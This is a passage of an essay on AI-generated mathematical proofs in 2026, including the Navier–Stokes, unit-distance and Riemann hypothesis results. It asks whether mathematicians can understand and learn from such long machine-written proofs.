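Mathematicians were much less happy with this proof than with the one in May. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Gómez-Serrano said that it "doesn't teach us much" as written, because it doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine, but that it could advance the field after serious rewriting. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao describes the loss as "lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed". Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford says that AI has not yet made the kind of creative leap that creates new mathematics.

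Maynard and Gómez-Serrano were talking about the first two weeks. Lei and Ren released Part I of their account before the end of September and Part II in November. They claim no original mathematical contribution, but they introduced a new linear model that makes the core of the flow easier to understand. Part I alone has at least 179 pages, compared with 166 for OpenAI's whole proof, partly because Lei and Ren explain how the pieces depend on each other.

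Other mathematicians have already used the theorem. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, show that close to any smooth solution there is another with the same initial velocity that blows up. They make the original flow vanish in a small region, then insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution there, so that the two flows don't interact. This result is new, but it is weak evidence that anyone has learned the idea behind the proof, because Cao and colleagues could have used OpenAI's solution knowing only that it exists.

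### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by AI, grouped into 372 families of problems. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) has started to search them for "instruments", his term for lemmas, constructions, inequalities and proof methods that others could reuse. He tries to separate new instruments from established tools and from new combinations of those tools.

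This is close to a search for new concepts, but in the text rather than the network. So far Xie has examined 38 families, about a tenth of the total. He identifies 11 patterns that recur across them, but calls his judgements of novelty provisional and sometimes mixed. It is too early to say whether the collection contains a new concept.

One of the manuscripts proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, in 49 pages. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said a few weeks later that he had reduced the argument to half a page. A half-page proof for experts omits much that they already know, but most of the first version's 49 pages were evidently not needed to convey the idea.

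Some AI manuscripts also contain errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the checking program OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision. One of the preprints was about unit distances in the plane. Bloom had called OpenAI's original proof of that result completely valid, so either the preprint contained a different version or the mathematicians missed the mistake. In another case, three AI reviews found nothing wrong with a repaired proof before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it. A manuscript that nobody has checked in Lean or studied closely is therefore a doubtful source of new ideas.

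### A proof too long to read

The most extreme case came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary written proof. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the Lean proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

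Alpöge did not fully understand the proof. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics. In ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Litt calls the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says no human understands it yet.

Within two weeks, several people had produced shorter or more readable versions. The table combines figures from Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Techno-Science's *Hipótese de Riemann* (2026) and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

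| Version | Form | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude | Lean | 17.4 million lines |
| Luke Sernau and colleagues, readable version | Lean | About 300,000 lines |
| Luke Sernau and colleagues, compact version | Lean | About 76,000 lines |
| rh-lean-roadmap project | Prose | 1,687 pages |
| Bartosz Naskręcki | Prose | 1,155 pages |
| Michael Rubinstein, incomplete draft | Prose | 265 pages |
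| Olga Holtz | Prose | 6 pages |

(Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and many outlets repeated the figure. He later said that it was a joke.)

The compact version is about 1/230 the length of the original and proves the same main results, so most of the original code was unrelated to the difficulty of the idea. The readable version is four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof is not the easiest to learn from.

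Rubinstein also published an outline of the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, one of its central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These two properties conflict in ordinary numbers too, since the only whole number strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,000 is 0. Number theorists have used such conflicts since the 19th century, for example to prove that π is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The proof combines this technique with theta functions and elliptic curves, which are also standard objects.

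That description makes the proof sound like a new combination of known ideas, but it is too early to be sure. AI did much of the work on the long prose versions, and as of the end of November nobody had completed an independent human review of them. An outline may also leave out whatever is new.

### New concepts or new combinations?

Schneier on Security's essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) sorts the AI results up to then into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and new uses of known techniques. Its clearest case of the first kind is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The AI had to find it among a huge number of possibilities, but people could check it quickly. Mathematicians can understand such a result fully and still may learn very little from it. The essay finds no case in which an AI developed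 a substantial new conceptual framework.

The later results don't clearly change this. The unit distance proof combines known ideas in a new way, with one bold choice. The Navier–Stokes proof extends a human programme through a long and delicate construction, so it both combines ideas and involves a lot of calculation.

However, the line between a concept and a combination isn't sharp. Mathematicians define every new concept in terms of older ones. For example, the natural slope of a knot is a ratio of two known quantities. Such a combination becomes a concept when people find it worth naming and using again. If geometers come to use number fields of growing degree as a standard tool, they may one day see the unit distance proof as the origin of a concept. Gowers, quoted by Gamburd, proposes a similar test. He wants to see AI prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising but that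 "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

### Will understanding keep up?

In 2022, Venkatesh, whose work with Ellenberg later turned out to be relevant to the unit distance proof, imagined a machine called Alephzero that teaches itself the graduate textbooks overnight. Gamburd recounts that Venkatesh focused on how such a machine would affect people and set aside whether it could enter realms beyond human comprehension. Venkatesh pointed out that machines and concepts "compete for a similar function", since both save people work. A powerful machine might therefore lead mathematicians to change their language and concepts so much that a mathematician today could hardly understand one from the near future, or be understood by them.

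In this scenario, people learn so much from the machine that the result is strange. Gamburd has a different fear, because he expects AI to soon produce proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime. He ranks proofs by how much of them a person has followed, and distinguishes these from proofs that nobody has read. He expects them because training depends most on whether a proof passes the proof checker, which doesn't test whether people can read it.

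Gamburd is right about the incentive, but developers could change it. Sernau and colleagues used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof and Lean to confirm that each new version was valid, and a developer could reward a system for doing this routinely. Gamburd also exaggerates the break with the past when he says that for three centuries mathematicians understood everything they certified, with a few contested exceptions. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of the 20th century, takes up more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors, and very few people have ever understood all of it.

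The number of results is a more serious problem. Nine mathematicians produced the short version of the unit distance proof. If each of the 372 families in the October release needed as many, there would be 3,348 positions to fill, and few people have the right expertise for any one of them. AI can write explanations faster, but people still have to read them. Understanding could therefore fall behind even if people were able to learn any one of the ideas. For this reason, Park argues that understanding is a capacity a country has to maintain by training mathematicians, rather than a product like a proof.

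Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, similarly separate knowledge from understanding. When the Lean organisations certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians gained good reason to accept the theorem, but not an explanation of why the argument works. Hadari and Koberda also suggest an experiment in which researchers build communities of artificial mathematicians with different abilities, concepts and standards, then compare the mathematics each develops. This could show which human concepts any capable community would reach and which are accidents of our history.

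Peter Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test", which Gamburd also describes, addresses the same question with a single system. A prover would receive only a deep conjecture by Ramanujan, with no outside data or theory, and would have to determine whether it is true. Sarnak predicts that it would fail, because the known proof depends on theories that people built over generations. The proofs of 2026 don't test his prediction, because the systems that produced them learned from human mathematics.

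### Bad writing and unlearnable ideas

People can fail to learn from a proof because it is badly written or because its idea is beyond them. Almost all the complaints about the Navier–Stokes paper are about bad writing. A human author usually spends months on approaches that fail, and so learns which steps matter and why the obvious alternatives don't work. Tao calls this surrounding knowledge a "penumbra", according to Superinteressante. A machine's final text may contain none of it, even when the idea is simple.

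To show that an idea is unlearnable, we would need to see experts fail to learn it from a good explanation. They might be able to check every step and still be unable to tell whether the method would work on a slightly different problem. Sawin was able to tell this for unit distances. For Navier–Stokes, researchers could ask people who have studied Lei and Ren's account to predict which changes to the equations would ruin the construction, then check the predictions by working out the answers.

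None of the proofs of 2026 has failed such a test. But people have put most of their effort into explaining the famous ones, and the rewriting began only months or weeks ago. If one of the October manuscripts depends on an idea that people can't grasp, experts who try to read it may conclude that it is badly written and move on to another.
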